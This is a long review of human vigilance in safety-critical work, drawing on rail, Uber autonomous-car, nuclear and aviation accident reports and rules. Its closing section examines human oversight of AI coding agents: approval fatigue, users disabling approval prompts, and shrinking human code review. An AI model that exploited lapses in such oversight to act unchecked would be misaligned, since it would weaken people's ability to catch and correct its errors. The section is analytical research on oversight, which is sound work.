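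*The Nation* (1989), a news column in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the company planned a new shift rotation and less comfortable chairs. The rotation was probably the better idea, since night work makes people sleepy even in uncomfortable chairs. But a bad shift rotation doesn't explain the video games, because people playing them are awake and have chosen to do something other than their work. That points to boredom and to managers who let it continue.

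The NTSB's *Metro-North Railroad Derailment* (2014) concerns a New York commuter train from Poughkeepsie to Grand Central that derailed in the Bronx at 7:19 a.m. on Sunday 1 December 2013. The train entered a curve with a 30 mph limit at 82 mph. Four people died and 61 were injured. The driver (called an "engineer" on American railways) had to slow the train for the curve, but he had fallen asleep for a reason that nobody had noticed.

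The NTSB concluded that the driver of the Metro-North train that derailed in 2013 had severe, undiagnosed sleep apnoea, a disorder in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep. A recent change in his working hours had made its effects worse. *NTSB cites sleep apnea in 2013 Metro North crash*, by the rail union SMART, reports that he had worked from late afternoon until early morning before moving to a shift that started between 4 and 5 a.m. The train derailed about three hours into his shift, at a time when he would have been off duty and quite possibly in bed under his old schedule.

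The half-hour breaks that restored Mackworth's observers would have done little for the driver, because breaks don't treat a breathing disorder or reset the body's clock. Limits on working hours wouldn't have revealed his apnoea either, because a person with apnoea can spend eight hours in bed and still wake up tired. The probable-cause statement, which the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) quotes in *NTSB confirms role of sleep apnea in deadly train accident*, also cites the lack of any company policy or federal rule requiring screening for sleep disorders. In a wider review of five accidents on the railway, the NTSB (2014) found that the driver's primary care had not adequately checked him for apnoea, and that such omissions were common.

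### The test car in Tempe

The most detailed of these investigations is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It describes how a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018. The woman was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and take over in an emergency. She had completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times.

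| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and withholds braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still withholding braking | Looks up |
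| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer left |

Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded its record of where the pedestrian had been, so it could not predict her path. Uber had deliberately added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. In signal detection terms, Uber set a strict criterion for the system and relied on the operator to catch whatever it missed, but the system did not alert her when it detected something.

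The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the phone for nearly 11 minutes (34% of the time), including once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her last glance down began six seconds before the impact and lasted five. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, so she was looking down for all the time in which a response could have prevented the crash.

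The NTSB's estimate of how long the operator had to brake seems cautious. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 243 feet from where it struck the pedestrian, and the NTSB calculated that the operator would have had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of that point. The board appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time to impact, but a braking car covers less ground than one travelling at full speed. At 44 mph, with the braking that police measured on that road, the car needed about 70 feet to stop, so it could have travelled another 173 feet before braking, which takes about 2.7 seconds. This strengthens the conclusion that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash.

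The investigators ruled out fatigue, partly because the operator had time to sleep seven hours before the day of the crash and more than twelve on each of the two nights before that. The Metro-North driver's case shows that having time to sleep doesn't guarantee sleep, but the phone is enough to explain where the operator was looking.

The board called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That may be true over the months she had worked there, but on this trip the show began streaming at 9:16 p.m., before the car reached a public road. She had planned to do something else, possibly because so many earlier trips had been uneventful, rather than drifting away from the task after half an hour of uneventful driving. In that respect, the trip doesn't look like the gauge experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, in which people stopped checking as the session went on.

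The board judged that the operator's failure to monitor was the probable cause, and that the company's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and found that the factory system would have avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but independent closed-course tests had similar results.

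### What accident reports can't show

Accident reports don't count the times that monitoring worked. Suppose crew members make 1,000 serious errors and their colleagues catch 990 in time. If the other ten end in accidents, investigators will find a failure of monitoring in all ten, even though monitoring worked 99% of the time. The 1994 review's finding of such failures in 84% of accidents is therefore much less surprising than it sounds. The board had also chosen accidents that involved crew errors. *Human Factors*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that pilots' performance contributed to only about 30% of 169 accidents involving major airlines.

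It is also hard to tell from accident reports what raises the risk, because nobody recorded how often crews were distracted on the flights that landed safely. Dismukes and his colleagues concluded that nearly half of the crew-error accidents they reviewed involved interruptions, distractions or preoccupation with one task. If crews are distracted for 10% of their flying time, distraction makes an accident about nine times as likely, but if they are distracted for half of it, distraction makes no difference. Casner and Schooler's simulator sessions provide some of the missing evidence, since being busy roughly tripled the share of callouts that their pilots missed.

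Peach Bottom is an unusual case because its lapses in vigilance came to light without an accident. Operators slept through parts of an unknown number of nights over five months, or about 150 nights. If nobody had tipped off the regulator, those nights would have counted as successful watches. An organisation that judges its vigilance by the absence of accidents can't distinguish nights when operators were alert from nights when they slept and nothing went wrong.

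The lack of a comparison with safe flights also creates false leads. The post-mortem on Eastern 401's captain found a tumour pressing on the part of his brain that handles vision, but the board left it out of its probable cause. Nobody examines the brains of captains who land safely, so a tumour like this can seem to explain a crash even if it played no part.

Hindsight is harder to correct for. Readers of the Miami report know that the controller's reading of 900 feet was right, just as readers today know which of the hundred alarms at Three Mile Island mattered. But the controller testified that he had no doubt at the time about the aircraft's safety. He said that brief errors in the displayed altitudes were not uncommon, and that he would have needed more than one sweep of the radar to confirm a real deviation. His criterion suited a display with frequent false readings.

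Tests carried out after an accident can overstate how far away an operator would normally have seen a hazard. In Tempe, a police officer who drove the car towards a colleague with a bicycle saw her from 637 feet away, but he was driving at 5 mph and knew that somebody would be standing there. People miss far more targets when targets are rare, so the test shows only the greatest distance at which an operator could have seen the pedestrian. The NTSB partly allowed for this by assuming that even an attentive driver might not look beyond the lane while going round a curve.

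Investigators may also name a person when the design made the lapse likely. By law the NTSB does not assign blame, but its statements of probable cause for all three crashes described here begin with the people at the controls. The Metro-North statement begins with the driver's "noncompliance" with a speed limit, although he was asleep at the time. In a 1994 letter about its review of crew errors, the board acknowledged that deficiencies in the aviation system may underlie such errors.

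One way to tell whether the person or the design of the job was at fault is to check whether other people in the same job did the same thing. Uber rarely checked its in-car videos, usually doing so only after someone reported a possible violation, yet it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. So many violations from so few checks suggest that the job produced the behaviour and that replacing one operator would not have removed the risk, although this does not excuse the operator for streaming a television show in a moving car.

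Hypervigilance is almost impossible to detect from these reports. Flight recorders store altitude and conversation, and the Tempe camera recorded where the operator was looking, but none measured how anxious or watchful the person had been over the preceding weeks. Interviews are a poor substitute. The Tempe operator told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed that she had not. If months of hypervigilance exhausted someone before an accident, the report would probably describe only the tiredness.

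### Staffing, schedules and management

The accident reports are more useful for identifying causes that experiments leave out. In a typical vigilance experiment, one rested volunteer watches for less than two hours, and the experimenter decides beforehand how many people watch, at what time of day, and who checks on them. At work, managers make those decisions, sometimes months before a lapse.

Uber's staffing decision is the clearest example. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. The company then gave both jobs to the driver, after installing a tablet that made the notes easier to enter. This allowed Uber to run more cars, but it left the driver alone and sometimes required her to look away from the road to enter notes. The NTSB believed that a second person provided another chance to spot hazards and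 reminded the driver of her job. Fraser's experiment supports the second point, and the driver probably would not have watched television next to a colleague who was doing the job properly.

Schedules mattered on the railway and probably at Peach Bottom. At both Peach Bottom and Uber, managers had the means to discover that people weren't watching but didn't use them. At Three Mile Island, the failure was in organisations further from the control room, which had correctly analysed the danger but didn't forward the analysis. Even an experiment that accurately measures individual observers' d′ can't detect these problems.

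These reports establish that such conditions were present, but not how much they contributed. Better evidence is sometimes available. Uber ran its cars with two people and later with one, and it had cameras pointed at the drivers in at least the later period. If it had reviewed a random sample of video from both periods, it might have learned, before anyone was killed, how often drivers looked away with and without a colleague beside them.

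## How aviation and nuclear power organise watchfulness

Some organisations decide in advance who watches, for how long and with what help. In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed to do this well, and the psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. Their work started the research on high-reliability organisations. Aviation and nuclear power also have detailed rules on working hours, rest, alarms and checks, some of which are older than that research. The evidence for these rules varies a great deal.

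### Field studies on aircraft carriers

In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls that the research group started with three organisations: the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The researchers relied on long observation because they knew too little about such organisations to write useful questionnaires.

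*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how planes land on an aircraft carrier. A landing aircraft hooks a cable stretched across the deck, and four engines below deck absorb the pull. Crews have to set each engine for the aircraft's weight. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can tear out the tailhook, and if it is too light, the aircraft can roll off the deck into the sea. Separate teams set the engines by hand in separate compartments, and people in two other places repeat the settings. As many as a dozen people may be following on the ship's voice channels. Experienced listeners didn't take in every word, but they reacted almost at once to anything that departed from the expected routine.

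By April 1987 aircraft had made 250,000 of these landings on the carrier *Enterprise*. The landings took about a million individual settings, and no recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced staff thought perhaps six or seven serious errors had occurred in the whole fleet over 20 years. Rochlin and colleagues estimated the rate of serious uncorrected errors at about one in a million settings.

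The record is impressive, but we can't tell from it how much the listeners contributed, because the Navy doesn't document wrong settings that somebody corrects in time. The listeners must be catching 99.9% of serious errors if crews make one in every 1,000 settings, but only 90% if crews make one in every 100,000.

Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck has a duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior first. Officers may criticise the decision later, but they don't punish mistaken stops, and they often publicly praise sailors who were right. In signal detection theory terms, the Navy has removed most of the personal penalty for a false alarm, which should lower the sailor's criterion for reporting.

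The crew also keeps some attention in reserve. Units normally work below capacity so that they can take over from one that fails. In the room that directs combat, several people are "just watching", keeping track of one another's jobs. Nearly the whole crew changes every 40 months or so. Rochlin and colleagues argue that, although this turnover ought to cause errors, constant training and newcomers' questions protect the ship from the complacency of settled routine.

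The closest thing to a comparison comes from a single aircraft carrier that lost two weeks of its training period to cost-cutting. Its crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers observing them had the impression that the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher.

### Unease as a routine

In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and a colleague named five hallmarks of high-reliability organisations: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, sensitivity to operations, commitment to resilience, and deference to expertise. "Preoccupation with failure" means treating small errors and near misses as signs of a possible problem with the whole system. On the carrier this was mostly a matter of procedure, although the phrase could also describe an anxious person. One sailor would read out a setting while another listened for a mismatch. A calm sailor can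 do this as well as a worried one, and probably better by the hundredth aircraft of the day.

The senior managers whom Fruhen and Flin interviewed said that their chronic unease was good for safety but bad for themselves. An organisation that depends on a manager's worry loses that protection when the manager goes on holiday or grows used to the risk. A rule that somebody must investigate every near miss within a week applies whether or not anyone feels uneasy.

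Such routines can be stressful. Rochlin and colleagues write that every form of redundancy creates its own kind of stress, and that people responsible for a task work under the critical eyes of others. Their study shows that a crew can share the work of keeping watch, but because they didn't measure anxiety or sleep, it doesn't show that sharing protected anyone from hypervigilance.

### Objections to the research

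Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied the accident at Three Mile Island, doubted that any such routines could prevent disasters in some industries. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his summary of that accident: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems with two properties that more alert operators would not change. These are interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways nobody planned for, and tight coupling, where one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

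Perrow and the political scientist Scott Sagan also argued that redundancy can backfire, because backups make a system harder to understand and encourage people to take risks. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the space shuttle *Challenger* as an example. Its joints had a second rubber seal in case the first failed. Confidence in the second seal helped persuade managers to launch, but cold weather affected both. A dozen listeners on a carrier could create the same false confidence if each assumed the other eleven were paying attention.

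The researchers who studied carriers replied that some organisations with all these hazards had very few accidents, so they must be doing something right. Leveson and colleagues think both sides made mistakes. Perrow's theory predicts high accident rates for airlines and nuclear weapons, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident. Perrow acknowledged that he might have judged an industry's complexity partly by its accident rate, which would make the argument circular.

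Leveson and colleagues argue that the other side's examples were not tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes. Rochlin and colleagues had also noted that rules such as five-mile spacing are deliberately cautious. With this spacing, a brief lapse of attention need not cause a controller to miss a problem, just as it need not cause a laboratory observer to miss a long-lasting signal.

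Leveson and colleagues also criticise the researchers for picking organisations with good safety records and looking for what they had in common. Suppose 80% of all hazardous organisations hold a briefing before each shift, and the briefings have no effect on safety. About 80% of the safest organisations will hold them too, and a researcher who visits only the safest organisations will probably list briefings as a cause of safety.

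Roberts concedes that most research in the field still selects its cases this way. She also tells a story, which she calls apocryphal, about an artillery crew in which one man stood aside with his arm out and fist clenched whenever the gun fired. Nobody knew why until a veteran explained that the man's job had once been to hold the horses. Successful organisations may have many habits like that, and an observer can't easily tell them from the habits that matter.

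Rochlin offered a partial answer in 1993, when he defined these organisations by the demands on them rather than by their records. For example, they have to be safe and productive, and they can't risk learning by trial and error. An organisation could meet this definition and still have a disaster, so in principle researchers could compare successes with failures, but few have done so.

Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. This fall of more than 99% can't be credited to the culture that Rochlin and colleagues described, because the Navy also introduced angled decks, better landing aids and more reliable aircraft over that time, and the counts aren't adjusted for how much it flew.

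Another objection is that letting everyone stop work is most effective when stopping is nearly always safe and causes little disruption. Leveson and colleagues point out that a sailor on a carrier can safely abort a landing because the sky around the ship is usually empty. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The carriers that the researchers watched were also training in peacetime and could delay flights in bad weather without serious consequences, whereas every delay matters to a company with a deadline. Before the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*, NASA gave its shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline.

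The field studies explain well how a crew can divide the work of watching, but they are weak evidence that this caused the good safety records. Each practice therefore needs its own evidence.

### Work-hour limits at US nuclear plants

Part 26 of the US nuclear regulations limits the working hours of people whose mistakes could quickly do harm, mainly operators, maintenance workers and guards. According to *Work hours* in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, as of July 2026 they may work no more than 16 hours in any 24, 26 hours in any 48, and 72 hours in any seven days. They must have ten hours off between shifts, or eight when a crew is changing its schedule, and a 34-hour break in any nine days.

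Plants must also prevent tiredness from building up over weeks. They can either give people a minimum number of days off, which for operators on 12-hour shifts averages two and a half a week, or limit each person's average to 54 hours a week over a period of up to six weeks. The 54-hour average still allows some very hard stretches, since over six weeks a person could work 72 hours a week for four weeks and 36 hours in total over the other two.

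The length of the averaging period therefore matters. According to the Federal Register (2011), plants had complained that the days-off rules were too complex, and the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute asked for a 54-hour weekly average over a quarter. That would have allowed nine consecutive weeks of 72 hours. The NRC instead adopted a six-week average, which gave plants a simpler rule but allowed less fatigue to accumulate than the industry's proposal.

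Both long-term limits stop applying to most workers during the first 60 days of an outage, when a plant shuts its reactor down for refuelling or repairs. Operators working on the outage must then have three days off in every 15, which allows about 67 hours a week on 12-hour shifts. Maintenance workers are required to have only one day off in seven, which allows 72 hours on the same shifts.

The limits protect the opportunity to sleep but do little about the other kinds of fatigue. The numerical limits are the same day and night, although plants have a general duty to consider the length, frequency and order of shifts. No limit applies to how long an operator may watch a panel without a break. The rule does encourage naps, because a plant needn't count a break as work if the person has a suitable place and a reasonable chance to sleep.

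The rest rules are weak on off-site help. A plant can phone someone at home for up to about 30 minutes during a rest break without counting the call as work or as an interruption of the break. Even a short call at 2 a.m. interrupts sleep, and the ships' engineers described earlier slept badly merely because an alarm might wake them.

The main limits on working hours at nuclear plants are old. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's earlier guideline, *Nuclear Power Plant Staff Working Hours*, aimed for an eight-hour day and a 40-hour week, and allowed shifts of up to 16 hours when problems made overtime necessary. It permitted 24 hours of work in any 48, according to the Commission's *Clarification of Nuclear Power Plant Staff Working Hours* (1992), so the present limit of 26 is slightly looser. Accident records support having some limit, since Folkard and Tucker found that risk had roughly doubled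 by the twelfth hour of a shift, but if anything they suggest one lower than 16 hours.

A plant can waive the limits for an individual, but the eCFR requires a supervisor to assess the person face to face no more than four hours before the extra work begins, and the plant must write down its reasons. In 2026 the NRC cited a decline in waivers since 2009 as proof that the limits had reduced fatigue. The decline shows that plants have learned to schedule within the limits, but not that operators are less tired or miss fewer faults. Each plant must review hours and performance every year, but only for people with heavy hours, repeated waivers or a fatigue assessment. Without similar figures for everyone else, nobody can tell whether heavy hours affected performance.

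Staffing is the main cost. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is 2.3 people working 72 hours each, 3.1 working 54, or 4.2 working 40.

### Changes proposed in 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise its regulations and cut unnecessary burdens. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June, would keep the 16-, 26- and 72-hour limits but make three changes to the rules around them.

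The first would let a plant use alternative fatigue controls for up to 60 days without asking permission when storms, epidemics or broken infrastructure force workers to stay on site. The NRC allowed similar arrangements, plant by plant, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Workers who can't go home to recover properly may need limits more than usual, but a plant that can't bring in a relief crew has few other options.

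Plants would also stop sending the NRC an annual report on waivers and fatigue, but would keep the records for inspectors. Supervisors could carry out fatigue assessments by video if a trained person is in the room with the worker. The NRC explains that a camera can't convey some signs, such as the smell of alcohol.

The NRC estimates that the whole package would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate applied to future savings. Most of the package concerns drug testing and physical security, so this estimate is a poor measure of what the fatigue rules cost. The NRC accepted public comments on the proposal until 27 July 2026.

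The NRC also grants exemptions to individual plants. According to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plant Gets All-Nighter OK*, a summary of an official notice, the NRC let the Palisades plant in Michigan use the looser outage limits for 60 days. The plant had promised a two-week recovery period over Christmas 2025, in which the affected staff would average no more than 48 hours a week.

### Hours and rest for pilots and controllers

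The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rewrote the duty and rest limits for pilots on US passenger airlines after a fatal crash in 2009, and the new rule, Part 117, took effect in 2014. Air traffic controllers have their own limits, and in 2024 the FAA announced longer rest between their shifts.

| | Nuclear operators | Airline pilots, two-person crew | US air traffic controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
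| Longest working period | 16 hours in 24 | 9 to 14 hours on duty, with 8 or 9 flying | 10 hours |
| Rest before the next one | 10 hours | 10 hours, including a chance of 8 hours' sleep | 10 hours, or 12 before a night shift |
| Longer break | 34 hours in any 9 days | 30 hours in any 7 days | 24 hours in any 7 days |

The pilots' rule accounts for the body clock. A pilot who reports after midnight may be on duty for only nine hours, while one who reports in the morning and makes one or two flights may be on duty for 14. Folkard and Tucker's figures on night work support a shorter limit at night, but not the exact difference. The FAA estimated that the rule would cost airlines $297 million and bring benefits of $247 million to $470 million, so it couldn't be sure that the benefits would cover the cost. The FAA left out cargo airlines because it expected their costs to exceed the benefits,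 although cargo pilots fly at night more than most pilots.

An airline can depart from these limits if it has an approved fatigue risk management system. The airline collects data on its crews, such as sleep records, reaction times and reports of fatigue, and has to show the FAA that its schedule is at least as safe as the standard one. This suits unusual routes better than fixed limits do, but the monitoring is expensive. It also usually relies on measures of sleepiness, because serious errors at a single airline are too rare to draw conclusions from.

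For controllers, the length of rest matters most when shifts rotate backwards. *Fatigue in a Bravery Culture* (Romero, 2016) illustrates the "2-2-1" schedule, in which a controller typically works two afternoon shifts, two morning shifts and then a night shift. A controller who finished a morning shift at 2 p.m. could start the night shift at 10 p.m., with eight hours to travel, eat and try to sleep in the afternoon. With 12 hours' rest, the night shift can't begin before 2 a.m. Sleep specialists recommended the longer rest, and sleep research supports it well, but the FAA didn't base the new rest times on a trial that counted controllers' errors.

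British rules have long limited controllers' time in position too. They allow no more than two hours' work without breaks totalling at least 30 minutes. Mackworth's observers recovered fully after half an hour, so the break is a sensible length, but most of their decline had happened well before two hours. The limit looks like a compromise between attention and staffing. If every two-hour turn ends with a half-hour break, a unit needs five controllers for every four open positions.

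Romero, a police captain, compared police command centres with nuclear power and air traffic control, and concluded that the latter two had effective measures against fatigue. His comparison describes policies and cultures, and can't separate the effect of rest rules from that of training, equipment or federal supervision, which also differ between the fields.

### Protecting attention in cockpits and control rooms

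Airlines have one pilot fly while the other, called the pilot monitoring, watches the instruments and calls out deviations and assigned altitudes. Fixed callouts give the pilot monitoring specific actions to perform instead of a vague duty to watch, and a missing callout can alert the pilot flying. Airliners already have two pilots, so the practice needs no extra crew. But in the simulator sessions described earlier, experienced pilots missed about a quarter of their callouts.

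A second rule, which pilots call the "sterile cockpit", has applied to US airline crews since 1981. They must avoid all non-essential tasks and conversation during taxi, take-off and landing, and in other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. In the simulator, pilots missed far more callouts when they were also doing something else, so removing some of those other tasks should help more than telling pilots to concentrate. The rule can't remove radio calls or a burned-out light, and nobody has shown how many accidents it has prevented.

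Control room operators have to divide their attention among alarms. EEMUA 191, a British engineering guide for chemical works, power stations and similar plants, gives benchmarks for how many alarms one operator can handle. In steady operation, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, one every five minutes is manageable, and one every two minutes is likely to be too demanding. More than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. Over a 12-hour shift, one alarm every ten minutes adds up to 72 alarms, and one a minute adds up to 720.

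The guide classes up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset as manageable, 20 to 100 as hard to cope with, and more than 100 as excessive. The operators at Three Mile Island had more than 100 in the first few minutes.

These benchmarks come from surveys of plants and the judgement of people who run them. No experiment established that operators begin to miss faults at exactly one alarm in two minutes, and an alarm that needs a long diagnosis takes more attention than one that needs a button pressed. The guide's reasoning is more solid than its numbers. Every alarm should require the operator to act, and engineers should remove, combine or suppress those that don't. That means reviewing thousands of alarm settings one by one, and a mistake can silence an alarm that somebody will need.

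### Planted tests

The pictures of weapons that airports project onto X-ray images, described earlier, give screeners frequent targets and immediate feedback. They also let the airport calculate screeners' hit rate, which it could never do from the few real weapons that turn up.

Bainbridge objected that deliberate failures would make people stop trusting the equipment. The feedback partly addresses this, because a screener learns within seconds whether a threat was planted and isn't left wondering whether the machine is broken.

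Measuring one person's hit rate accurately takes many tests. If a screener catches about 85% of planted threats, a hit rate based on 50 of them has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to three points takes around 540 planted threats. At one in every 45 images, the rate in the airport experiment described earlier, the screener would have to check more than 24,000 images, which takes about 80 hours at five images a minute. When managers rank staff on a month's results, the differences between them may be due to chance.

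All the airport studies described earlier used planted images, so they can't show how much the images improve detection. The reasons for using them are the results of laboratory experiments and their usefulness for measurement. They take little time because they make up only about 2% of the images, but somebody has to keep the library of threats up to date so that screeners don't learn to recognise the pictures.

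Nuclear plants use planted tests as well. They send drug-testing laboratories disguised samples whose contents they know, and the NRC's 2026 proposal would require fewer such samples. Plant guards face mock attacks, which NRC inspectors evaluate. When plants calculate guards' days off, they may exclude shifts worked during these exercises, so the exercises can reduce guards' rest.

### Reporting without punishment

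Most errors in aviation have few witnesses, unlike a wrongly stopped landing on an aircraft carrier. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots, controllers and others can report hazards and their own mistakes. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. The FAA usually doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported the event within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA's independence from the FAA matters because people would have less reason to report their mistakes to the agency that issues their licences.

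A pilot who misreads an altitude and notices in time has nothing to gain from telling an employer who might discipline them. A reporting system that protects pilots from discipline gives them a reason to report the error, and the airline may discover that 30 others have misread the same display. This lets an organisation learn from errors that people have already noticed, without asking anyone to be more alert.

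It is hard to prove that the system prevents accidents, partly because the number of voluntary reports is a poor guide to safety. Suppose pilots make 1,000 errors in a year and report 10% of them. If they make only 500 the next year, but greater trust leads them to report 30%, the number of reports rises from 100 to 150. A manager who demands fewer reports may only discourage people from reporting their errors.

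Investigators can still use the reports to learn what kinds of errors occur and why. The main drawbacks are that the reports take up analysts' time and that some careless people go unpunished. The second drawback is why the protection excludes deliberate violations.

### Independent checks and resident inspectors

Nuclear plants require a second engineer to check safety calculations independently and a third person to approve them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers* explains that this was why the NRC left such engineers out of the fatigue rule. If a tired engineer miscalculated the load on an emergency generator, two colleagues would have a chance to notice, whereas an operator who opened the wrong valve might not be able to correct the mistake.

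This is a reasonable way to decide where rest matters most, but it depends on the checkers being rested, and the rule doesn't cover them either. In the earlier example, two reviewers working from the same diagram each missed 20% of faults, and 11% got past both. If fatigue raised each reviewer's miss rate to 30% and their errors remained equally correlated, about 18% would get past both. The second check would still help, but over 60% more faults would get past the pair than before.

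Independent checks also take skilled people's time, and Leveson and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe. They prefer to remove the hazard or make the error impossible, for example with connectors that fit only the right socket. An interlock works without anyone being vigilant, as long as somebody maintains it.

The NRC's resident inspectors are a check from outside the company. They work at the plant full time, so they can walk into a control room unannounced. The Calvert Recorder's *Fewer nuke plant inspections considered* reports that Calvert Cliffs in Maryland had two resident inspectors, and that the NRC spent roughly 4,500 hours inspecting the plant in 2018.

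Familiarity with a plant should help an inspector notice when something changes, much as expectation helped the listeners on the carrier, but it might also make the inspector too comfortable with the people there. Nilsen (2026) reports in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* that an NRC employee told CNN inspectors had found significant problems that plants had missed. This shows that outside checks add something, but not how much, because the claim includes no count. Relying on them alone is risky. The NRC already had resident inspectors at its plants in 1987, yet it learned of the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom from a tip.

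Nilsen reports that an internal NRC document proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40%. Officials said the cut wouldn't affect resident inspectors. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* reports that NRC staff also want to retire eight of 11 security inspection procedures, including the one for fitness-for-duty programmes, which cover fatigue. They would move the most important parts into two new procedures. If the NRC also stops collecting annual fatigue reports, it will depend more on inspectors to ask for the records, while planning fewer inspection hours.

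The NRC also has a workload problem. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that it lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that many of those who left were among the most experienced, and raised concerns about burnout among the remaining staff.

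## What carries over to the oversight of AI systems

People who supervise AI agents mostly decide for themselves how to keep watch, unlike flight crews and reactor operators. A coding agent usually asks its user before it runs a command that could do damage. The user can approve each request individually, approve whole classes of requests in advance, or turn the requests off. After many routine requests, some people approve them without checking them, which is called approval fatigue.

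### Records of how people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records of customers using Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (each lasting from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

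Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That may well be right, but interruptions per turn are an imperfect measure of watchfulness. An agent that doesn't stop for approval probably has longer turns, so there is more time to interrupt each one. If experienced users' turns last nearly twice as long, they interrupt no more often per minute than beginners do. An interruption also doesn't always mean that somebody noticed a mistake. In a sample of 500,000, people stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections 32% of the time, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much 17% of the time.

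Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's public API, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the records and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. In the sample of nearly a million actions, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

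Anthropic also studied its own staff and found that Claude Code completed about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier. According to a later report, described in Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026), agents started by employees worked six times as many hours in August 2026 as people did on comparable tasks. In an April survey, 20% of employees said their work had changed from doing tasks to managing Claudes. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn.

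That figure is a share of sessions, not working hours, so it doesn't show how much of the day people spend supervising. Business Today also reports that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Overload could explain some of this, but an agent also waits while its user is at lunch. The report's 17 interviews give more direct evidence of overload. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes one engineer who described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

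### Review when output grows

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a business software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

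| Share of code changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the increase in unreviewed changes, because the total number of changes tripled. For every 100 changes at the start, there were about 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing more work in total while covering a smaller share of the code.

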